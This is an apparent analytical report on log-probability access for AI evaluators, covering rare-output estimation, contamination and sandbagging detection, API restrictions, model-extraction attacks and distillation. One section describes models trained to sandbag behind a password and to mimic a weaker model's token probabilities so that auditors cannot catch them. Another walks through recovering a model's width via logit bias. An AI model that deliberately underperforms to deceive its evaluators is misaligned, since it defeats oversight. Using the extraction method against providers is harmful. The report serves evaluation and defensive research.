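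Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a cheaper way to count every wording. They used importance sampling, which draws replies from a second model that misbehaves more often and then corrects for the difference. If p(y) is the probability that the original model gives reply y, q(y) is the probability that the second model gives it, and h(y) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k replies is

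(1/k) Σᵢ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)

For example, suppose the second model gives a harmful reply half the time and the original does so once in 10,000 replies. Out of 500 replies from the second model, about 250 would be harmful, with an average weight of 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001.

The method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Angell and colleagues also showed why rare replies matter. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests at temperature zero. It gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests when they sampled 10,000 replies to each at temperature 1.

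Angell and colleagues made the second model by altering the original's internal activity, which requires its weights. The correction needs only p(y), which scoring provides, so an evaluator could try writing the replies with another model and scoring them on the one under test. Angell and colleagues leave a version that uses only prefilling and output logits to future work. But if the second model rarely writes the harmful replies that the original is most likely to give, a few replies receive enormous weights and the estimate becomes unstable, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains.

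Liu and colleagues avoid a second model. They pause a batch of partly written answers at intervals, group them by how likely they seem to end in the rare behaviour, and continue more copies from groups that would otherwise have few. Each group keeps its original total weight, so the estimate is right on average however the groups are formed. Liu and colleagues used the model's internal activity to sort the answers. An evaluator who could resume the model from a partial answer might use a separate classifier instead, and would then not need log-probabilities.

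A precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to other prompts. Angell and colleagues used another model to write 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to make them more persuasive. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase. An evaluator with a limited budget may learn more from trying 25 paraphrases than from measuring the original request very precisely.

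### Rare prompts instead of rare replies

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the related problem of estimating what share of random prompts would make a model produce a particular token. The models ran at temperature zero, so each prompt always gave the same next token. Log-probabilities alone cannot give this share, because they describe one prompt at a time.

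Wu and Hilton used three small models and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Python code tokens. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs for each combination of model and text type, and then limited each method to 65,536 runs.

The importance sampling methods searched for prompts that triggered the token, using gradients, which show how a change to the input would affect the token's logit. The alternative, activation extrapolation, recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts and estimated how often such activity would be extreme enough to produce the token. The best version of this method split each recorded pattern into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 patterns into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It assumed that the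 two parts vary independently.

Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, later found that importance sampling often failed to find any prompt that produced the rarest tokens and so gave an estimate of zero. The original comparison had partly hidden this by adjusting every method's estimates using the true probabilities. An evaluator would not know the true probabilities and so could not make this adjustment, and an estimate of zero for a real danger is an especially serious error.

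These methods need gradients or internal activations, so an outside evaluator with only log-probability access could not use them. Wu and Hilton also tested only single-token outputs from models with at most four layers, so their results are weak evidence about long answers from leading models.

### Memorised questions and deliberate underperformance

A model may score misleadingly high because it saw the test questions in training, or misleadingly low because it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Log-probabilities have proved more useful for detecting the first problem than the second, though reasoning models have made them less useful for that as well.

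*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) checked its own test sets for memorised questions using a test called CoDeC. CoDeC measures how much the average log-probability of a question changes when other questions from the same set are placed before it. These related examples usually make an unfamiliar question easier to predict, but they help little if the model has already memorised it. CoDeC requires log-probabilities for text that the evaluator supplies.

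Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten methods for detecting whether a model has been trained on test questions. They trained a model on answers to half the questions in six test sets, which raised its scores by about nine percentage points, and checked whether the methods could tell the two halves apart. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random question from the trained half above a random one from the other half, so guessing would score 50%. Several simple methods based on log-probabilities scored about 73%, and one that also used a comparison model scored 89%.

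Further training by reinforcement learning lowered these figures on every test set, because it brought the log-probabilities of seen and unseen questions closer together. When Wang and colleagues trained advanced reasoning models on worked answers as a last step, most detection methods did little better than guessing, because the models had also become more confident on similar unseen questions. A negative result from such a test is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model has not seen the questions.

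A score well below chance is a classic warning sign of sandbagging. A model that knows nothing should get about 25% on a four-option test, so one that scores 5% probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. But in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), small models told to underperform tended to favour one answer position instead. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), shuffled the options to look for this pattern. Reading the probabilities of all four letters would show it with fewer samples, but the paper warns that a capable model could imitate an ordinary distribution of answers.

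*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to take that warning seriously. One team trained five models, two of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and a second team tried to identify those two. When it was not allowed to train the models, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. The sandbagging models were harder to catch when the first team had trained them to copy a weaker model's chosen tokens, and harder still when they also copied its token probabilities. An evaluator who compared the log-probabilities of these models with those of an honest weak model would probably have found little difference.

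This was a demanding test because the first team deliberately shaped the probabilities. A model that started sandbagging on its own might control its probabilities less well. Training each model on a single correct answer was the most effective remedy in the study. It restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it requires permission to train the model.

### Averaging over reasoning traces

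When a model reasons before it answers, the answer's probability depends on what the model happened to write first. If x is the question, a the answer and z a reasoning trace, the total probability is

P(a | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × P(a | x, z)

The sum covers every trace the model could write, so nobody can calculate it exactly, as *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) notes. An evaluator can estimate it by sampling K traces and averaging the answer's probability after each one, an approach that *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) also uses:

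P(a | x) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ P(a | x, zₖ)

The evaluator still has to generate K full traces, but each trace supplies a probability instead of a single right or wrong answer. Let q be the answer's probability after a trace and p the average of q over all traces. Counting sampled answers gives an estimate with variance p(1 − p)/K, while averaging the probabilities gives a variance of Var(q)/K. The table shows how much of the variance remains when half the traces lead to one value of q and half to another.

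| q after half the traces | q after the other half | Variance left, compared with counting answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 70% | 30% | 16% |
| 90% | 10% | 64% |
| 99% | 1% | 96% |

Reasoning models seem to be closer to the last row. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) measured how confident gpt-oss-20b was in its eventual answer at each step of its reasoning on mathematics problems. Its confidence was mostly near 0 or 1, and the jump usually came well before the reasoning ended. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), vision-language models tended to be more confident in an answer the more often their reasoning mentioned it, even when the answer was wrong. Neither paper measured the saving for an evaluator, but if the last row is typical, log-probabilities would replace only about 4 of every 100 traces.

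How much log-probabilities help in measuring a rare answer depends on why the answer is rare. If one reasoning trace in 10,000 leads the model to give a dangerous answer, the evaluator needs thousands of traces to find it, with or without log-probabilities. If every trace ends in a decision to refuse but leaves a 0.0001 chance of the dangerous answer, the evaluator can detect that chance by scoring the answer after a handful of traces. Evaluators seldom know in advance which case applies, and a low score after a few traces doesn't rule out the possibility that a rare trace would lead to the dangerous answer.

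Cutting traces short could save more. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five models produced 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. Stopping there would roughly halve the cost, but an evaluator can't be certain where that point is until they have seen the full trace.

Angell and colleagues propose extending importance sampling to reasoning models by weighting the trace and answer together, though they have not tested it. The weights could easily become unstable. If the log-probabilities from the two models differ randomly by about 0.05 per token, the differences over a 10,000-token trace add up to about 5, which changes a weight by a factor of roughly 150. The evaluator would also need log-probabilities for the reasoning.

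### Tools and altered probabilities

Log-probabilities are also harder to use on tasks with tools, because there is no fixed answer to score. In a hacking test, what the model writes next depends on how the target system responded to its last command. An evaluator could compute the log-probability of one successful transcript, but the model might have succeeded in many other ways, so the evaluator has to run the attempts.

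The log-probabilities may also not match the behavior of the system people use. If a product applies a top-p of 0.9, it may never draw the token with a probability of 0.05 in the five-token example, which would make the answer impossible despite its score of 0.0001. A separate filter that blocks dangerous replies would create a similar mismatch.

A provider might also round the log-probabilities or add noise to them to protect details of the model. Random noise of about 0.1 per token would typically change the estimated probability of a five-token answer by a factor of 1.25, and of a 200-token answer by a factor of about 4. Evaluators can check for such changes using answers that are common enough to count. If scoring gives an answer a probability of 10%, that answer should appear between about 80 and 120 times in 1,000 samples.

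### What the same result costs with samples

Whether an evaluator needs log-probabilities depends largely on the length of each attempt. The table shows the cost of running enough attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success, or to apply the rule of three if there are none. The costs are based on a price of $10 per million tokens and exclude reading the prompt.

| Success rate | Attempts | Short answer (50 tokens) | Answer with reasoning (10,000 tokens) | Hacking attempt (1 million tokens) |
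|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $0.15 | $30 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $15 | $3,000 | $300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $1,500 | $300,000 | $30 million |

For a few prompts with short answers, sampling is an inexpensive way to measure rates down to about one in 10,000. It captures every wording of an answer and the effect of any filters, and it needs no special access beyond a generous rate limit. Scoring answers with log-probabilities becomes much more valuable for rarer answers or thousands of prompts, as in the experiment by Jones and colleagues.

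Log-probabilities help least in the other two columns, where sampling is most expensive. They only slightly reduce the number of reasoning traces needed, and they cannot replace a hacking attempt. An evaluator with $3,000 to spend on one hacking task could rule out a success rate above about 1%, and log-probability access would not lower that limit.

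## The 2024 extraction of model internals and the limits on public interfaces

OpenAI once let customers see log-probabilities for its most capable models. In March 2024, two research teams showed that customers could combine these with logit bias to work out part of a model's internal design. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. OpenAI and Anthropic have since also withdrawn sampling settings from their newest models, mostly without explaining why.

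### Why logits reveal a model's width

A language model first condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Its final layer then uses a fixed table of weights to turn that list into logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. The length of the hidden state, called the model's hidden dimension or width, is much smaller than the vocabulary. The first Llama models, which Meta released publicly, have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

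Suppose the model that had to name Australia's capital has a width of 2, so its hidden state is a pair of numbers. Its final layer uses the first number as the logit for "Sydney", the second as the logit for "Canberra", and twice the second minus the first as the logit for "Melbourne". A hidden state of (2, 1) produces the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example, and a hidden state of (1, 4) produces 1, 4 and 7. An outsider who saw only the logits would soon notice that the third can always be calculated from the other two. Only two of the three logits can vary freely, so the width must be 2.

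A real model's lists of logits also lie in a space with no more dimensions than its hidden state. An outsider can find the hidden state's width by sending different prompts and collecting the full list of logits for each. Each new list adds a dimension until the number of lists reaches the width. After that, every new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones.

Rounding blurs this cut-off slightly, so researchers use singular value decomposition, which measures how much the lists vary in each independent direction. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tried it on six public models and estimated the width to within 1 on five. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and further tests showed that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

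### Reading logits through a restricted interface

No commercial interface returned full lists of logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside R, the model's usual first choice. If z is a token's original logit and y the log-probability that the interface returned, then for each biased token i

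zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

In the example, a bias of 10 raises the logit of "Melbourne" from 0 to 10, so its log-probability is 8 higher than that of "Sydney". Subtracting the bias from this difference gives −2, the original gap between the two logits.

An attacker who recovers log-probabilities for four tokens per request would need 25,000 requests to cover a 100,000-token vocabulary for one prompt. Finding the model's width doesn't require the full vocabulary, because the number of prompts and the number of tokens per prompt need only be slightly larger than the width.

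An evaluator could have used the same trick to look up the probability of any token, however rare. This would have partly replaced scoring, which means getting log-probabilities for text in the prompt. Carlini and colleagues report that OpenAI's interface allowed scoring until 2023, when OpenAI removed the required combination of settings.

### What the attacks recovered

Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five OpenAI models, with OpenAI's permission.

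| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths. The team extracted the final layer of only ada and babbage, to keep the other models' weights secure. Carlini and colleagues say GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 were also vulnerable.

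The second team, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), found the same weakness at about the same time. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo and found a cut-off between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only push the estimate up. About 500 corrupted lists would explain the difference. Their estimate of 4,096 is less certain than the figures OpenAI confirmed. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, though a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token could have many more.

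Neither team came close to copying a model. Even the final layers they extracted were incomplete, because many combinations of weights and hidden states produce identical logits. For example, doubling every number in the hidden state and halving every weight leaves the logits unchanged. Carlini and colleagues recovered the weights only up to an unknown transformation of this kind. They recovered no earlier layer and see no obvious way to do so, because the calculations before the final layer are not linear.

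If gpt-3.5-turbo had 7 billion parameters, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its final layer would hold about 410 million parameters, or 6% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for that layer. But the width was a trade secret, and it gives a rough idea of a model's size, which developers had deliberately kept private.

Logits can also leak details of the input. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), simple classifiers given only a model's top 20 logits could predict features of the input that the question was not about. They beat chance with as few as 100 examples. This could matter to a company whose product puts private text into the prompt, but it matters much less in an evaluation, where the evaluator usually wrote the prompt.

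### Defences that would leave room for evaluators

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack before publishing. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. Carlini and colleagues don't list the changes but say they were similar to the defences in their paper. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI had restricted log-probabilities and was relying on the high cost of the remaining attacks.

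Removing log-probabilities alone does not stop the attack. A customer who can still set logit bias can raise a token's bias until it replaces the model's first choice, and the bias needed equals the gap between the two tokens' logits. The best version of this method needed 3.7 requests per logit, while the best method with log-probabilities needed one request for every four logits. Removing logit bias would stop every attack in the paper, but customers have legitimate uses for it, such as blocking unwanted words. Other options include adding noise to the logits, limiting the number of biased requests per prompt, and refusing requests that use both logit bias and log-probabilities.

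Of these defences, adding noise would directly damage evaluators' measurements, while removing logit bias would affect them little if they had scoring. Scoring is poorly suited to this attack because it gives only one token's value at each position, and an attacker needs values at the same position for more tokens than the model's width. For a model with a width of 4,096, the attacker would have to submit more than 4,096 continuations of each of more than 4,096 prompts. That is about 17 million scores, in a pattern that no ordinary evaluation would produce.

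Carlini and colleagues object that request limits are hard to enforce, because the company would have to track every customer and an attacker could open many accounts. Neither problem is serious when the company deals with a few named evaluators under contract. The risk that someone extracts the final layer is therefore a good reason to restrict public access to log-probabilities, but a weak reason to deny them to vetted evaluators.

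Finlayson and colleagues argue that public access does more good than harm. The space that contains a model's logits can serve as its signature, because two different models are very unlikely to share the same space. If the logits change but the space stays the same, the developer has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the space changes too, the developer has probably retrained the whole model. An evaluator could use this to check that the model on sale is the one they tested. But the check needs the same lists of logits as the attack, so a company that blocks the attack also blocks the check.

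### How OpenAI's reasoning models lost the settings

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. According to a reply in the OpenAI user forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, none of the company's reasoning models had offered log-probabilities since then. GPT-5, released in August 2025, also rejects temperature and top-p at every effort level. *Temperature in GPT-5 models* records that a user who requested a temperature of 0.1 from GPT-5 nano was told in an error message that only the default value of 1 was supported.

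OpenAI relaxed the rule slightly with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* says that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 accept temperature, top-p and log-probabilities when reasoning effort is set to "none", and return an error if a request includes them at any other level. "None" was the default on GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so customers could use all three without changing the effort level.

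The default reasoning effort changed again in April 2026, rising to "medium" with GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). A forum user pointed out in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* that GPT-5.4 accepted a temperature setting when the customer had not set an effort level, but GPT-5.5 did not.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as it stood on 25 November 2026, keeps the same rule for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" reasoning level, so their customers cannot set temperature or top-p or see log-probabilities. LLM Reference, an independent catalogue, dates OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra to 3 September 2026. ARC Prize's results for that model include a score with no reasoning, which customers cannot reproduce under these rules.

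Settings that an API permits do not always work. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a forum user tested several models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned five alternatives per token, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when the user asked for two or more alternatives. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 and an error from GPT-5.4 mini. Evaluators who plan to rely on log-probabilities should try them on the exact model before designing the test.

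One user in the same discussion believes that OpenAI may silently apply a top-p of 0.98, because some models had previously rejected every other value. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If it is true, sampling can never produce a token from the least likely 2% of the probability mass. Evaluators who sample for rare answers should ask the developer for its default sampling settings.

### What customers can set today

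Anthropic has also restricted sampling settings. Its guide for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a September 2025 model, told customers to set either temperature or top-p and warned that setting both would cause an error. Anthropic dropped temperature, top-p and top-k in Claude Opus 4.7, which AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* dates to 16 April 2026.

OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that sampling settings such as temperature "will be ignored". Anthropic's own interface returns an error instead. An evaluator who uses a reseller could therefore report a result at temperature 0.2 when the model ran at its default temperature.

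The table compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a smaller OpenAI model with its reasoning switched off, and recent Claude models.

| Setting | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Terra, reasoning off | Recent Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Not accepted | 0 to 2 | Values below 1 rejected |
| Top-p | Not accepted | Accepted | Dropped on Opus 4.7; can cause an error on Haiku 5.5 |
| Log-probabilities | Not available | Up to 20 alternatives per token | No option in Anthropic's model guides |
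| Answers per request | Up to 128, without tools | Up to 128, without tools | No option for several in Anthropic's model guides |
| Reasoning effort | "Low" to "max" | "None" | "Low" to "max" |

The limit of 128 answers applies to Chat Completions, the older of OpenAI's two main interfaces. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra can use tools only through the newer one, Responses, so the option to request multiple answers doesn't help in a hacking test, where the model needs tools.

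Reasoning is becoming compulsory on Anthropic's strongest models too. Anthropic says customers could switch it off on Claude Opus 5 only at "high" effort or below. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, and Claude Fable 5.2, from 9 November, always reason. A comparison in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* shows that Claude Fable 5.2 runs at "high" effort by default.

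Neither company lets customers read the full reasoning. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* explains that responses omit it by default and that customers can ask for a summary. OpenAI has also offered summaries, and its *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* describes how customers pass the reasoning back in encrypted form so that the model can continue from it.

Anthropic has also restricted what customers can do with that encrypted reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a customer edits an earlier part of a conversation and sends it back with later reasoning attached. The customer can drop the affected reasoning instead, but the model may then use many more tokens.

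This affects long evaluations that rely on compaction, such as the UK AI Security Institute's 50-million-token runs. Evaluators who summarise with their own software would have to adapt it or switch to Anthropic's version, which still works. If they overlook the problem, a model that has lost its reasoning could look less capable than it is.

Evaluators have also lost prefilling, a possible substitute for scoring. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that prefilling causes an error on Claude Fable 5.1.

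### Reasons stated and reasons inferred

The companies have given reasons for only some of these limits. Carlini and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, say that both companies changed their interfaces because of the attack. Anthropic says it encrypts reasoning and restricts editing to prevent distillation. In its guides, OpenAI gives no reason for rejecting temperature, top-p and log-probabilities while a model reasons, and only suggests other settings, such as effort and maximum output length. Anthropic also gives no reason in its release notes for rejecting sampling settings on Claude Haiku 5.5.

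The forum user who traced the missing log-probabilities back to o1-preview thinks OpenAI stopped providing them because it was already altering the numbers to hide special tokens, but offers no evidence for this.

A model has the same final layer whether or not it reasons first, so log-probabilities from GPT-6.1 Terra could expose the same width with reasoning off as with reasoning on. OpenAI must therefore have some reason for treating the two modes differently other than the more obvious one, protecting the model's design. That explanation could still apply to GPT-6 Astra, which has no mode without reasoning.

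Security may be another reason to fix the temperature. Carlini and colleagues point out that users with free control over temperature and top-k could recover logits through repeated requests. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens with logits zᵢ and zⱼ is exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T), where T is the temperature. A token whose logit is 10 below the top one appears once for every 22,000 appearances of the top token at a temperature of 1, and once for every 148 at a temperature of 2. Someone who counts tokens at the higher temperature can therefore estimate small probabilities with far fewer samples, provided no top-p or top-k limit removes the unlikely tokens. An evaluator looking for a rare first word could benefit in the same way.

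Watermarking might be another motive. Anthropic's release notes say that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may lack the company's statistical watermark if the customer changed the sampling settings. That would be a reason to stop customers from changing them, but Anthropic removed the settings from Claude Opus 4.7 more than six months before it announced that the model's text carries the watermark. It's also possible that the companies don't want to support settings that make a reasoning model perform worse.

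### What an evaluator loses with a customer's access

An evaluator with only a customer's access has the fewest measurement controls when a model runs in its strongest mode. The evaluator can set GPT-6.1 Terra's temperature and read its log-probabilities with reasoning off, but the model may then fail tasks it could solve with reasoning on. Turning reasoning on lets the evaluator test those tasks, but only by sampling answers. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 can be tested only in this second way.

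Measurements with reasoning off are a poor substitute for measurements with it on. A model might begin a dangerous answer 1% of the time when it replies immediately and almost never after it has reasoned about the request. Reasoning could also make dangerous answers more likely, if it lets the model work out instructions that it couldn't produce immediately. To find out which effect occurs, the evaluator would have to sample answers with reasoning on, and would then hardly need the measurement with reasoning off.

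Sampling from the strongest models is expensive when the answer is rare. Looking for an answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts takes 30,000 attempts per prompt. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that would cost $12,000 on Claude Fable 5.2, priced at $40 per million tokens, and $15,000 on GPT-6 Astra, priced at $50 per million.

For hacking and other long tasks, the loss is smaller than the table suggests because customers still control the settings that matter most: effort level, run length and number of attempts.

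The hidden reasoning is a more serious gap in such tests. When a model fails, its full reasoning might show that it misunderstood the task, gave up early or failed on purpose, but a summary may leave that out.

Comparisons over time will also get harder. An evaluator who tested GPT-4o at temperature zero in 2024 cannot repeat the test on GPT-6 Astra with the same settings. The evaluator could instead rerun GPT-4o at a temperature of 1, but only until 14 January 2027, when OpenAI plans to shut the model down.

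## Distillation and the case for withholding token probabilities

Carlini and colleagues recovered models' widths and, in two cases, the final layer, but a competitor usually wants a model's abilities rather than its dimensions. One way to get them is distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs or token probabilities of another (the teacher). AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. A rival who distills a company's model without permission gets abilities that the company spent far more to develop.

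A student model learns more from token probabilities than from plain text, which gives developers a good reason to keep the probabilities from the public. That reason applies less clearly to a few evaluators under contract.

### What a student learns from one token

A distiller who can see the teacher's probabilities trains the student to match them at every position in a text. Let qₜ(i) be the probability the teacher gives to token i at position t, and pₜ(i) the student's probability. The usual loss, which training tries to reduce, is

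L = Σₜ Σᵢ qₜ(i) × log(qₜ(i) / pₜ(i))

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two models agree completely and grows as they diverge.

A distiller who sees only text doesn't know q, just the token yₜ that the teacher happened to produce. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the loss then reduces to ordinary cross-entropy on that token, as if the teacher had given it a probability of 100%:

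L = −Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ)

In the example about Australia's capital, the teacher gives "Sydney" 66.5%, "Canberra" 24.5% and "Melbourne" 9.0%. Suppose the student gives them 80%, 10% and 10%. Training raises or lowers each of the student's logits in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability.

| What the student sees | How often | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
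| All three probabilities | Always | −13.5 | +14.5 | −1.0 |
| Only the word "Sydney" | 66.5% | +20 | −10 | −10 |
| Only the word "Canberra" | 24.5% | −80 | +90 | −10 |
| Only the word "Melbourne" | 9.0% | −80 | −10 | +90 |

Training on the probabilities moves the student towards the teacher every time, while training on text moves it the wrong way two times out of three, because the sampled answer is "Sydney" and the student becomes even more confident in it. But if the teacher's text was sampled at a temperature of 1 with no top-p or top-k limit, the three text rows, weighted by how often they occur, average out to exactly the first row. Text therefore gives the same training signal on average, but with much more noise, which a distiller can reduce by collecting more text.

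An outsider would have to sample about 460 replies to estimate the probability of "Canberra" with a standard error of two percentage points, whereas one reply with log-probabilities gives the exact figure. The advantage is much smaller when the teacher model assigns nearly all the probability to one token. If that token has a probability of 99.9%, the student model learns almost as much from the token alone as from the whole distribution.

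Probabilities also let the distiller soften both models' distributions with a temperature above 1. At a temperature of 1.5, the teacher's probability for "Melbourne" rises from 9.0% to 14.8%, so the student learns more about how the teacher ranks unlikely tokens.

*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that standard token-level distillation requires the teacher and student models to share a tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. If the teacher treats "Canberra" as one token and the student splits it in two, their probabilities can't be compared token by token. A rival whose model uses a different vocabulary can work around this, but it can't use the teacher's probabilities directly.

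### Text against probabilities at equal data

*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods using the same teacher, student and training problems. Both were Qwen3 models, the teacher with 30 billion parameters and the student with 4 billion. The scores are averages over four mathematics competitions.

| Training method | Needed from the teacher | Average score |
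|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 15.6% |
| Imitating the teacher's answers | Text | 17.3% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities | Token probabilities | 32.8% |
| An improved version of the same method | Token probabilities | 35.3% |
| Learning from rubrics the teacher wrote | Text | 45.9% |

The teacher scored 56.5%. Matching its probabilities raised the student's score by about 17 points, while imitating its text raised the score by less than 2. The difference seems to support withholding probabilities, but some of the 17-point gain probably came from the student practising on its own mistakes. That student wrote its own answers and learned from the teacher's probabilities at each step, whereas the imitating student studied answers the teacher had written in advance.

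The rubric method suggests that a student can learn from a teacher's text alone, without its token probabilities. For each problem, the teacher wrote four answers, compared them with eight attempts by the student, and drew up four to twelve criteria for a good answer. It then checked each attempt against the criteria, and the student learned to score higher. On one competition, the method matched the best score of standard probability matching with 1,600 training samples instead of 15,400, but it needed extra requests to the teacher to write and apply the rubrics.

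It also worked with a proprietary teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Using only text from that model, the student improved from 24% to 65% on the same competition.

These results come from one small student and from problems with clear right answers, so the ranking may differ for other skills. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (Ghita, Desai and Boier, 2026) studied a very different task, sorting financial headlines into 35 categories, using cut-down versions of a larger model as students. The balance between the new skill and general knowledge depended most on whether the students learned from the teacher's reasoning or only from its final labels. Students trained on reasoning regained some of the general knowledge they had lost when the model was cut down. Among students trained only on labels, those trained on text kept their remaining general knowledge, while those trained on probabilities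 lost more. The text method changed far fewer of the student's weights, which may explain this difference.

If reasoning is this valuable to a copier, hiding it may protect a developer more than hiding log-probabilities does.

### Campaigns that worked from text

In 2025 OpenAI said that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, might have used large-scale automated queries to distil OpenAI's models. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) note in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that OpenAI alleged misuse of its public interface rather than a break-in. The case provides little evidence about the value of log-probabilities, because OpenAI offered them on some models but not others.

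Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, the company said three Chinese developers had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers against rubrics, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
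| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in long tasks, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use in long tasks |

Anthropic attributed the campaigns using internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. The announcement includes no response from the three companies. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check who was responsible or how much the campaigns improved the resulting models.

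The outputs Anthropic describes are all text. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would produce a substitute for the hidden original reasoning. DeepSeek also used Claude's grading as a source of rewards for training another model, much as Hong and colleagues used the teacher's rubric checks in their experiment. According to its guides, Anthropic doesn't offer customers log-probabilities, so the campaigns presumably had none.

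If Anthropic's account is right, withholding log-probabilities did not stop three companies from trying to copy Claude on a large scale. It may still have made copying more expensive or less effective.

### Higher costs and easier detection

The extra cost of collecting text is unlikely to deter a large company. At 1,000 tokens per reply and $10 per million tokens, 16.5 million replies would cost about $165,000. If token probabilities had let the distillers use a tenth as many replies, they would have saved about $150,000, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

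A better argument for withholding token probabilities is that it makes distillation easier to detect. Anthropic says it recognises distillation by huge numbers of similar requests, spread over many accounts and aimed at a few valuable skills. The campaigns averaged only about 700 exchanges per account, so few accounts would have stood out by volume alone. A distiller who needed a tenth as many replies could use a tenth as many accounts and would be harder to notice. Withholding probabilities forces distillers to send more requests, which gives the developer more time to catch them. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

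The possible harm is also hard to reverse, because a developer that closes an account still cannot recall a model that a rival has already trained. Anthropic adds that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so a copied model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An evaluator's wish for a smaller standard error can look minor compared with these risks.

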